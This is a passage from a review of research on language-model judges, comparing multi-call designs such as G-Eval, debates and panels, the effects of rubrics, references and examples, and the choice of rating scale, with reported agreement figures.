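4. Average the scores. The original method uses a probability-weighted score, which repeated sampling approximates.

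Wang's group asked for the score at the start of each reply and cut the reply off after 20 tokens. The model had its evaluation steps but couldn't work through them in writing before scoring. The researchers consider this a weakness of G-Eval, because a full explanation in each of the 20 replies would cost far more.

*BatchEval* (2024) is based on the observation that people grade a response partly by comparing it with others they have seen. The model scores ten responses in one prompt. Each batch mixes responses with high and low scores, so that no response looks good only because the others in its batch are poor. The framework then regroups the responses and repeats the scoring. Wang's group used five rounds. The method requires a model that can handle long prompts, and with Llama 2 13B it helped only with batches of two or three.

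Another design adds a second call to check the first. Biskupski and Kleber show the model the original grading task and its own complete answer, and ask it whether its reasoning and verdict are correct. If the model finds an error, it writes a new explanation and a new verdict.

In a debate, several copies of a model exchange arguments before a verdict. ChatEval gives each copy a persona, such as a critic or a scientist, and has them discuss two responses and choose the better one. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) describes a more adversarial form: two models defend opposite answers for three to five rounds, then a judge reads the transcript and picks the winner.

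In a panel, several models score the same response without communicating, and a program takes the average or the majority verdict. PoLL, a 2024 design, replaces one large judge with several smaller models from different developers. According to Kalra and Tang, it costs about a seventh as much as GPT-4.

Verdict is an open-source library for building multi-step LLM judges from components called units. A typical unit has a prompt, a model, a rating scale and fixed input and output formats, and the library checks that each unit's output fits the next unit's input. To build G-Eval, for example, a developer can have GPT-4o write the evaluation steps once, have the cheaper GPT-4o-mini score each response five times, and add a unit that averages the scores.

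The designs differ greatly in the number of model calls they need:

| Design | Calls per response or pair |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 |
| G-Eval with 20 samples | 20, plus 1 for evaluation steps that every response can share |
| BatchEval, ten responses per call, five rounds | 0.5, but the model reads each response five times |
| Second-call check | 2 |
| ChatEval, three personas, two rounds | 6 |
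| Two-sided debate, three to five rounds | 7 to 11 |
| Panel of nine models | 9 |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost. *BatchEval* reports closer agreement with people at a lower cost, while Wang's group lists the extra tokens as a drawback. They may be using different baselines. BatchEval needs far fewer calls than a method that samples 20 scores, but it processes each response five times, compared with once for a plain prompt.

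### G-Eval and BatchEval against a plain prompt

Wang and colleagues ran both frameworks on GPT-4o in their study of programming tasks, so the plain GPT-4o judge is a direct baseline. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Translation | Generation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 79.11 | 57.02 | 23.15 |
| G-Eval on GPT-4o | 77.14 | 63.05 | 26.19 |
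| BatchEval on GPT-4o | 81.32 | 63.04 | 22.46 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, plain prompt | 70.27 | 68.51 | 18.10 |

The better of the two frameworks on each task raised plain GPT-4o's correlation with human raters by 2.21, 6.03 and 3.04 points. But a user wouldn't know in advance which framework would do better, and each one lowered the correlation on one task. The gain on summarization also disappears under Spearman's correlation, where plain GPT-4o scored 24.52, slightly above both frameworks.

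Even the largest gain, 6 points on generation, could be due to chance. Both judges scored the same 150 responses, and by a rough calculation the standard error of the difference between them is 3 to 5 points, so the gain is at most two standard errors. Switching to DeepSeek-V2.5 with a plain prompt raised agreement on generation by 11 points, nearly twice as much as either framework did, but lowered it on translation by almost 9.

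The frameworks helped more when the judge compared two responses and could declare a tie. The next table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge's verdict matched the one derived from the human scores. Random guessing would match on 33% of pairs.

| Judge | Translation | Generation | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 57.3 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| G-Eval on GPT-4o | 64.7 | 54.7 | 34.3 |
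| BatchEval on GPT-4o | 65.3 | 52.7 | 36.3 |

Part of G-Eval's gain may come from how it handled ties. It counted each of the 20 replies as 1, 0 or −1 and declared a tie if their average was between −0.7 and 0.7. Wang's group chose this cutoff so that about a third of the pairs would be ties, as in the human labels. The plain prompt had no such adjustment. But BatchEval made similar gains without a reported cutoff, so tie handling is unlikely to explain all of G-Eval's gain.

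Neither framework made the comparisons reliable. On translation, GPT-4o without a framework gave the same verdict in only 13% of cases after the two responses swapped places. The frameworks raised this to 17% and 21%. On summarization, they raised GPT-4o from below chance to about chance.

### Having a model check its own verdict

Biskupski and Kleber tested the second call on their harmfulness and accuracy data with six models, each with three prompts for the first verdict. Nearly all of the 18 combinations of model and prompt did worse with the second call. F1 fell by 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell most for the small models Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

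For GPT-4o, the loss is about five verdicts out of 534, too few to show that checking does harm. GPT-4o also had few errors to correct, since its F1 was already as high as 0.96. But a method that doubles the number of calls should produce some benefit, and the smaller models had more errors to find. Qwen2.5 7B also made more formatting mistakes in the second call, especially on the longest items.

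The likely reason is that the second call adds no information. The same model reads the same response, along with an explanation supporting the first verdict. Biskupski and Kleber cite earlier research on self-correction, which found that language models often fail to improve their answers without outside feedback and frequently make them worse. A check against a reference answer or a test result, however, could reveal something the model had missed.

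### Debates and combined designs

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared ChatEval with the same model working alone. The judges saw pairs of answers to 650 questions, each pair in both orders, and the study measured how often the two verdicts contradicted each other. The answers in easy pairs came from models of very different ability, while those in hard pairs all came from one model.

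With Qwen3 4B, debate raised the share of contradictory verdicts from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. With Qwen3 30B, it raised the share from 18.0% to 26.1% on easy pairs but lowered it from 64.9% to 51.8% on hard ones. That improvement is doubtful, because the study's main results report only 41.3% for Qwen3 30B without debate on the hard pairs. Repeated runs of this model differed very little, so chance can't explain the gap between 64.9% and 41.3%. The researchers also tried a single round, a different persona and simultaneous instead of sequential arguments, and debate still did worse than the model alone.

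This test measures consistency, not agreement with people, but the two are related. Across 13 models, the share of contradictory verdicts had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on the adversarial part of LLMBar, which has human labels. If debate makes a judge this much less consistent, it is unlikely to bring the judge closer to human raters.

Kalra and Tang report better results for a more structured exchange. Their design for JudgeBench uses four calls to GPT-4o to argue for and against each of two answers, and a fifth to pick the correct one. It scored 63.6%, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o alone. This design requires the model to state the weaknesses of both answers, which a discussion among personas may not do. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% without any framework and the reasoning model o1-mini scored 65.7%, so a better model was at least as effective as five calls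 to a weaker one.

Kalra and Tang's largest gain was on ExpertQA, a dataset in which specialists checked the facts in answers about subjects such as medicine and law. The Verdict judge made three separate judgments with explanations, had GPT-4o check each one, and pooled the results. It scored 79.2%, compared with 64.7% for plain GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that second calls don't help, because the gain could come from the prompt, the explanations, the pooling or the checks. They took the baseline from a public leaderboard, which used a prompt they didn't write, and they don't report a version without the checks.

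Kalra and Tang's design scored 96.4% on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, and plain GPT-4o scored 96.0%, a difference of two prompts. Kalra and Tang work for Haize Labs, which develops Verdict, so independent tests of the same designs would be useful.

### When pooling helps

Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three judges are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so it is right on 89.6% of items. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right on 80% of items, however many judges vote.

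Real judges are somewhere in between. Suppose that on 10% of items every judge is wrong, for example because they all prefer a long answer to a correct one. On the other 90%, each judge is wrong one time in nine, independently of the others, so its overall accuracy is still 80%.

| Errors | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| Half shared | 80% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
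| Fully shared | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, adding judges can remove independent errors but not shared ones, so accuracy can't rise above 90%. The large-model judges of the code summaries shared a preference for long answers, so a vote among them would have produced the same mistake.

Averaged scores work the same way. If one model rates toxicity 0.3 points too high and another 0.1 points too low, their average is only 0.1 too high. If both rate it 0.3 too high, the average is also 0.3 too high.

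Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that some models tend to rate too high and others too low. They averaged the scores of every possible group of three judges built on different models, with any prompts and scales. The mean bias was 37.0% smaller than a single judge's on sentiment and 34.6% smaller on toxicity. These gains are small, about 0.03 and 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

These are reductions in bias, so they don't show whether the pooled scores were more accurate on individual sentences. The reductions are also measured against the average judge, and a careful user might have picked a better one.

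With the same prompt and scale for all three models, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%. Using one model with three different scales is a useful comparison because it also takes three calls. On toxicity, this reduced the error by only 4.6% when the scale from −3 to 3 was left out. Including that scale gave a seemingly better reduction of 25.2%, but only because it had an unusually large bias that the other scales diluted. Different models therefore helped more than different scales for the same number of calls. Most of the benefit came from adding a second judge, and using more than three added little.

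### Panels against their best member

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a harder test, comparing a panel with its most accurate member. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli also used response pairs from RewardBench.

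| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel matched its best member on MNLI and was clearly worse on the other three datasets, despite using nine times as many calls. A panel can still help a user who has no human labels and so can't tell which judge is best. The best judge varied by dataset, with Qwen3-32B best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly chosen member by 4.5 points on average. According to Kohli, the PoLL study also compared its panels with the average judge, which would explain why it reached a more favourable conclusion.

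To measure how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli calculates the number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to 2.0, and the limit for any number of judges would be 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. On RewardBench, φ was 0.44, the same as in the middle row of the invented example.

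This overlap makes unanimous verdicts less trustworthy than they look. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. People's errors also overlap, since some items are ambiguous, but they overlap less than the judges' errors do. Kohli estimates that groups of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three language datasets.

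Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduced the overlap in their errors. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. With one exception, more elaborate ways of counting the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors. The exception, an unstable method, closed more of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

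*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat less overlap among ten open models. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, the average error correlation was 0.206, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore adds some independence, but much less than the number of judges suggests.

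*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that panels were slightly more consistent than single judges. A panel of three strong models contradicted itself on 6.7% of easy pairs and 24.5% of hard ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for its best member. With three weaker models, the rate fell a little more, from 13.3% to 11.6% on easy pairs and from 41.5% to 40.0% on hard ones. Any vote should improve consistency somewhat, because it cancels random fluctuations.

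Neither this study nor Kohli's gave the single judge as much computation as the panel. In Kohli's tests the panel had more computation and still didn't win, so it would be unlikely to win on an equal budget. The small gains in consistency are harder to attribute to the panel, since three calls to its best member might have produced them as well.

### Choosing judges with a limited budget

Human labels can show which judges are worth adding. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats this as choosing which judge to call next, given the verdicts so far. A judge with poor overall accuracy may still help on one type of item, and an accurate judge may add nothing if its verdicts duplicate those already collected. Sending JudgeLM's least confident cases to GPT-4 was a simple version of this approach.

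The number of human-labelled items also limits how large a panel can usefully be. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) considers panels that use human labels to learn how to interpret each combination of verdicts. For instance, the labels may show that when judges A and B approve a response and C rejects it, C is usually right. Three judges with yes-or-no verdicts can produce 8 combinations, but nine can produce 512. With 200 labelled items, most of the 512 would never occur in the data, so a smaller panel could give better verdicts even if each additional judge added useful information.

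## How does what the prompt contains change agreement?

A better prompt still needs only one model call and takes little extra compute, whereas debates and panels need several calls. Besides a rubric and a reference answer, a grading prompt can contain worked examples, which are responses that people have already scored.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed some parts of the judge's prompt to see how much each one matters. They used BiGGen Bench, a benchmark with nine kinds of task, such as reasoning, using tools and following instructions, for which people wrote detailed criteria. The full prompt contains the instruction, the response, a reference answer that deserves a 5, a criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5. If the instruction is to explain photosynthesis to a child, the criterion might be whether the answer avoids words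 that a child wouldn't know. The description of a 1 might then be "relies on technical terms throughout", and that of a 5 "uses only everyday words". The judge writes feedback before giving the score.

The table gives the correlation between human scores and the judge's scores, averaged over five replies. "Criteria" includes the score descriptions.

| Contents of the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
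|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

For both models, removing the criteria lowered agreement more than removing the reference answer, and removing both lowered it by more than the two separate drops combined. For GPT-4o, agreement fell by 0.075 without the criteria, by 0.028 without the reference answer, and by 0.179 with both removed. So each can partly substitute for the other. A judge can infer the probable criteria from a good answer, and specific criteria make a reference answer less necessary. With neither, the judge has to guess what the raters valued.

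The two models' agreement with human raters differed by only 0.025 with the full prompt but by 0.141 without criteria or a reference, so the weaker judge depended more on the prompt.

A poor prompt is hard to detect from the scores alone. GPT-4o's five replies were almost as consistent without criteria and a reference (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.896) as with both (0.908).

Yamauchi and colleagues also deleted some of the five score descriptions. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked at least as well as describing all five, so the judges could apparently infer the middle of the scale. This would save a lot of writing for anyone with hundreds of criteria. But the study covers two models from 2024 and only English text. If the human raters worked from the same criteria, part of their benefit also comes from giving the judge the standard that the raters used.

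### Reference answers

Someone has to supply the reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had GPT-4o write one for each instruction and gave it to 11 weaker open models, which chose the better of two responses. The 1,385 pairs came from five datasets with human preferences, including LLMBar and MT-Bench. Their method, RefEval, works as follows:

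1. GPT-4o answers the instruction.
2. The judge receives the instruction, the two responses and GPT-4o's answer, which the prompt presents as effective and factually correct.
3. The prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference, to compare how closely each response matches it, and to discourage material that goes beyond it.
4. The judge names the better response without explaining why. It does this twice, with the responses in both orders.

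The 11 judges agreed with humans most often when the prompt gave them both a reference and directions for using it. With that prompt, RefEval, they matched the human choice in 79.1% of cases on average, compared with 72.3% with a basic prompt from the LLMBar study. They reached 74.0% with an older prompt that included the same references but gave little guidance on using them. With the researchers' own instructions and no reference, they reached 73.7%, or 75.8% according to the paper's results for individual judges.

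The next table shows some of the individual results. GPT-4o, which was not one of the 11, used references it had written itself.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Fuller instructions | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
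| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 86.8% | 87.6% |

Small judges gained far more than large ones. Mistral 7B gained 23 points, 14 of them from the fuller instructions alone, without a reference, while Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each gained less than a point in total. The pattern also held when the judges scored one response at a time. The average rose from 67.8% to 73.6% for the 11 open models, but only from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1.

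A judge can also write its own reference before it compares the responses. This raised accuracy by 0.6 points for models with up to 9 billion parameters and by 1.6 points for the two largest open models. References written by GPT-4o, used with RefEval, raised the small models' accuracy by 9.2 points. A small model evidently gets little help from its own reference when it can't answer the question well.

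The gain also depended on the kind of question. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the wrong answers are polished, RefEval raised average accuracy from 61.7% to 74.9%. On MT-Bench's open-ended conversations, RefEval reached 76.7%, but another prompt with no reference reached 76.5%. A reference is most useful when it settles what a correct response must contain. RefEval's instruction to discourage extra material suits LLMBar, but it could lead the judge to penalize a good response that takes a different approach or adds something useful.

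The references don't always have to be excellent. References written by Tulu 2 7B, a small and fairly old model, raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 71.0% to 73.1%, close to the 73.5% it reached with GPT-4o's references. Llama 3.1 70B hardly improved with Tulu's references (83.2% to 83.4%) but reached 85.6% with better ones. Extra references added little. Voting over judgments based on three different references raised average accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2%, and using five raised it to 82.3%.

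Strong judges may still benefit from references that people have checked. Shi and colleagues took 23 items that GPT-4o had judged wrongly in the adversarial part of LLMBar and had an expert correct the references without seeing the responses. GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole set of 319 items rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five items. Its score could hardly have gone down, because the researchers edited only items it had got wrong. Three other judges gained 1.8 to 1.9 points, which is better evidence because the items were not selected based on those judges' mistakes.

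In the programming comparison by Wang and colleagues, the missing references therefore probably hurt the small judges more than GPT-4o.

### Worked examples and separate criteria

An example can convey a standard that is hard to put into words. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using school essays that trained raters had graded. The original rubrics came with 10 to 18 example essays. On an argumentative essay task, cutting these to three (one high-scoring, one medium and one low) lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the raters from a Kendall's tau of 0.437 to 0.387. On another task, GPT-4o's tau fell by only 0.008. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on the argumentative essays barely changed, from 0.576 with the full set to 0.571 with three.

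The researchers also had the judges grade five qualities of the argumentative essays, such as organization and word choice, in separate calls. They then added three examples and some context about the task to the rubrics. GPT-4o's average tau over the five qualities rose from 0.45 to 0.54, while Llama's fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.52. Because they added the examples and context together, the comparison can't show which of them helped GPT-4o.

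Much shorter examples can help too. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) is a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, with about 2,600 criteria written by experts. The judge decides whether a report satisfies each one. Adding a few examples in brackets to a criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised agreement with expert verdicts by 1 to 4 points of macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the possible verdicts. The examples show what would satisfy the criterion, so the judge has less to interpret.

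### Rubrics that a model writes or rewrites

In the same study, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points when a language model expanded the experts' criteria with its own qualifiers and examples. *ResearchRubrics* attributes the drop to shifts in meaning and emphasis. If the experts judged the reports against the original criteria, even sensible requirements that the model added would have produced disagreements.

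People can repair such rubrics. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model drafted rubrics for judging proposed bug fixes. The judge's kappa with human raters was 0.38 when it used these drafts. Agreement improved markedly after experts corrected errors and deleted unnecessary constraints. Of the fixes the judge accepted, the share that people also considered valid rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

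A more cautious method rewrites only the unclear parts of a rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether disagreement among judges can reveal those parts without any human labels:

1. Split the rubric into separate clauses.
2. Have five judges apply each clause to a sample of responses. The panel included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.
3. Select the clauses on which the judges disagree most, up to half of them and at most five.
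4. Have Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite these clauses, using the disputed responses and the judges' reasons.
5. Score new responses with the revised rubric.

They set their hypotheses before scoring, and also had the model rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. On SummEval, the set of machine-written summaries, the judges agreed with each other more after the targeted edits (alpha rose by 0.069), while the random edits produced almost none of this gain. But agreement with the human experts didn't improve (Kendall's tau changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On a set of medical conversations and a set of chatbot dialogues, the edits had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

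The judges had come to interpret the disputed clauses the same way, but their interpretation was no closer to the experts', and the editor had no way to learn from the procedure which interpretation the experts used. In the study by Shi and colleagues, giving judges references also raised their agreement with each other, from 76.6% to 81.4%, but there their agreement with people rose too. Agreement among judges is therefore a poor sign of whether an edit worked.

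Han and Kim also had the model rewrite each whole rubric once, with an instruction not to add anything new. This made no detectable difference to agreement with human raters on any dataset, whereas agreement fell sharply in *ResearchRubrics*. The instruction not to add anything is the most likely reason for the difference, although the judges and tasks also differed.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tests a method that fixes one interpretation of the criteria, requires the judge to support its score with passages from the text, and then adjusts the score to match how human raters use the scale. Agreement improved in most of the settings tested on four benchmarks, and scores changed less when the researchers reworded or reordered the criteria. The last step may account for much of the improvement, since it addresses calibration directly.

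*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a classifier that predicted judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone, without the responses being judged. This could mean that certain phrasings push judges toward "yes" or "no". But some criteria are also harder to meet than others, so the rubric text would help predict even a perfect judge's verdicts.

### Letting a program revise the prompt

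When human scores are available, a program can try many prompts and keep the one whose scores agree best with them. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the online-shop conversations from the soft prompt study. GPT-5.4 nano and an open Gemma 4 model each scored 500 chatbot replies in sequence, starting from a G-Eval prompt. After 20 replies, and then at growing intervals, a program revised the prompt using the human scores collected so far.

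The researchers tried five ways of revising the judge's prompt. In the simplest, a larger model reads a sample of scored replies and writes twelve new rubrics. The program then compares these with the current rubric on a test batch and keeps the best one. Two other methods leave the instructions unchanged and search for the most useful set of worked examples. In the fourth, GEPA, a model reviews the judge's mistakes and rewrites the instructions, and the program keeps several versions that succeed on different replies. The fifth, SIMBA, adds either a rule or an example at each step.

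The best setups brought the average error down to about 0.5 points on the five-point scale for both judges. No method was best for both, and some did no better than others that used far fewer tokens. Small differences between methods are unreliable because each setup was run only three times.

Kleinkop's group then changed the mix of scores partway through. In one set of runs, mostly low-scoring replies came first, followed by higher-scoring ones. The table shows how much smaller the error was than with the original prompt.

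| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, new rubrics | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA and then examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, examples only | 39.7% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | 58.7% | 31.3% | 51.0% |

The new rubrics had more than halved the error, but did worse than the original prompt as soon as the mix changed. They presumably reflected which scores were common as well as what separates good replies from bad ones. This lowers average error as long as most replies deserve similar scores. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this specialization likely but don't claim to have proved it. The change affected the prompts with selected examples less, and later revisions recovered part of the loss.

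In these tests, three people scored every reply immediately, which few companies could arrange. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used only 30 scored answers. Adding 20 of them to the prompt as examples raised agreement on the other ten from 0.80 to 0.86 (1 would mean identical scores), but ten answers are too few to establish a gain of that size.

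### When does more detail help?

All these additions make the prompt longer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested prompts with different levels of detail on ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their base prompt gave little more than the task and the scale. The short version added fuller instructions and three or four examples. The long version also explained the points on the scale, listed scoring principles, set out steps for reasoning and gave more examples.

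| Prompt | Toxicity, alpha with human ratings | Answer checking, share of errors that were lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.910 | 81.3% |
| Short | 0.916 | – |
| Long | 0.941 | 52.4% |

More detail in the prompt made almost no difference when judges rated the sentiment of 501 sentences, which ten people had also rated. Alpha was between 0.963 and 0.964 with all three prompts. Detail helped somewhat with toxicity, where a definition was more useful because people agree less about what is toxic (alpha among the raters was 0.68, compared with 0.86 for sentiment). But most of the gain came from one rating scale, from −3 to 3, on which judges with short prompts rated too high.

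In the answer-checking task, the judge received a question from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very hard questions), Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer and the correct answer, and decided whether Gemini's answer was right. Average accuracy was 96.5%. The prompt's level of detail changed accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, but it affected whether the judge's errors were lenient (accepting a wrong answer) or strict (rejecting a right one).

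Two judges with the same accuracy can give the same model different scores, depending on how many of their errors are lenient and how many are strict. A judge with 96.5% accuracy would make 21 errors on the 600 questions. At the base prompt's rate, about 17 of those errors would be lenient and 4 strict, so the judge would overstate Gemini's score by 13 answers, or about 2 percentage points. At the long prompt's rate, the split would be 11 to 10, and the errors would almost cancel out.

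The accuracy figures should be read with caution because most of the reference verdicts came from the judges themselves. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and setting agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 items, and people decided the other 47. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges would therefore count as correct. This problem affects the comparison between prompts less. A third of the combinations used the long prompt, so if it had led most judges to a different verdict on an item, agreement would have fallen below 90% and a person would have decided.

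They recommend minimal prompts, among other cheap settings. This is reasonable for sentiment, but their results on toxicity and leniency support more detailed prompts for less clear-cut tasks.

The effect was larger in the soft prompt study by Janusko and colleagues, where replacing the short rubric with the annotators' own guideline raised toxicity alpha from −0.398 to 0.757 for Qwen 3.5 9B and to 0.644 for Llama 3.1 8B. The guideline states that 1 is the worst score and 5 the best, which may explain much of Llama's improvement, because it had partly reversed the scale. On bias and personalization, the guideline raised agreement for some models and lowered it for others. With the short rubric, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters agreed with people about personalization more than the 9B version did (0.22 against −0.13), but with the guideline it agreed less.

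Longer instructions can also lower a weak judge's agreement with people. Thakur and colleagues had LLM judges grade trivia answers using four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens. As the prompts grew, the three best judges' agreement with people stayed about the same or rose slightly. The weaker judges' agreement fell, perhaps because they could not follow so many instructions at once.

By contrast, the weaker judge on BiGGen Bench depended more on a full prompt, but the added text served a different purpose there. Checking whether a trivia answer matches the reference needs little explanation, so detailed rules gave weak judges more to process and little useful information. On BiGGen Bench, the criteria described what the raters were looking for, which no judge could have known from the instruction alone. Detail seems to help most when the standard is open to interpretation and the prompt describes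 how people applied it.

A judge that is weak at a task also has more room to improve, and the weaker judge is not always the smaller model. On the argumentative essays, GPT-4o initially agreed with the raters much less than Llama 3.1 70B did. The edited rubrics raised GPT-4o's agreement to about Llama's level but did not improve Llama's.

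## How do the rating scale and side-by-side comparison change the verdict?

A grading prompt also has to specify the form of the verdict, either a score on a scale or a choice of the better of two responses. Developers often choose a scale for convenience and convert the scores later, assuming that a 4 out of 5 means the same as an 80 out of 100.

### Scales from 0 to 5, 10 and 100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption on people as well as models. They took 25 items from each of six datasets: chatbot answers (MT-Bench), summaries (SummEval), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), moral dilemmas (MoralChoice), sentence pairs rated for similarity (STS-B) and texts about social groups rated for toxicity (ToxiGen). Twelve graduate students scored all 150 items three times, once on each scale. Six models,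 from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, did the same. Both groups could use fractions such as 3.5 on every scale.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is high when scores differ a lot between items and little between raters of the same item. For n items and k raters, the version they used is

ICC = (MSᵢ − MSₑ) / [ MSᵢ + (k − 1) · MSₑ + (k/n) · (MSᵣ − MSₑ) ]

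MSᵢ measures how much the items' average scores vary, MSᵣ measures how much the raters' average scores vary, and MSₑ measures the remaining variation. Each is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. In the earlier example of a judge that scores four responses a point too high (2, 3, 4 and 5 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4), MSᵢ is 3.33, MSᵣ is 2 and MSₑ is 0. The ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 0.5 × 2), or 0.77, although Pearson's correlation is 1.

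The first two columns of figures show the average human score and the six judges' average score. The last two show the reliability of each group's average score.

| Scale | ICC, people with judges | Average error, share of scale | ICC among people | ICC among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

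Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement. Its lead over the 0–100 scale is only 0.013, which is too small to be very meaningful with 150 items. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval around 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89.

The 0–10 scale was more consistently weak, with the lowest agreement of the three scales for five of the six judges. When the researchers ran Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash at four temperatures each, the 0–5 scale gave higher agreement than the 0–10 scale all eight times.

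However, the human scores may partly explain the lower agreement on the 0–10 scale. The six men in the group agreed with each other less on that scale (an ICC of 0.836) than on the other two (0.904 and 0.898), while the six women were about equally consistent on all three. The judges' agreement with the men fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, but their agreement with the women fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The judges agreed with each other most on the 0–10 scale. The eight reruns used the same human scores, so they can't rule this explanation out.

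The best scale also varied by dataset. It was 0–5 on four of the six, 0–10 on MT-Bench and 0–100 on sentence similarity. With 25 items per dataset, these differences could easily be due to chance.

In a separate test without human raters, the six judges scored nearly 5,500 items on all three scales, and the researchers compared each judge's scores across the scales. After conversion to a common range, the average ICC across the scales was 0.949 on ToxiGen but 0.740 on MT-Bench. Mistral 7B reached 0.479 on MT-Bench, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.868. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the inconsistency would probably have appeared even if they had scored the same item twice on one scale.

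### Finer scales and a scale centred on zero

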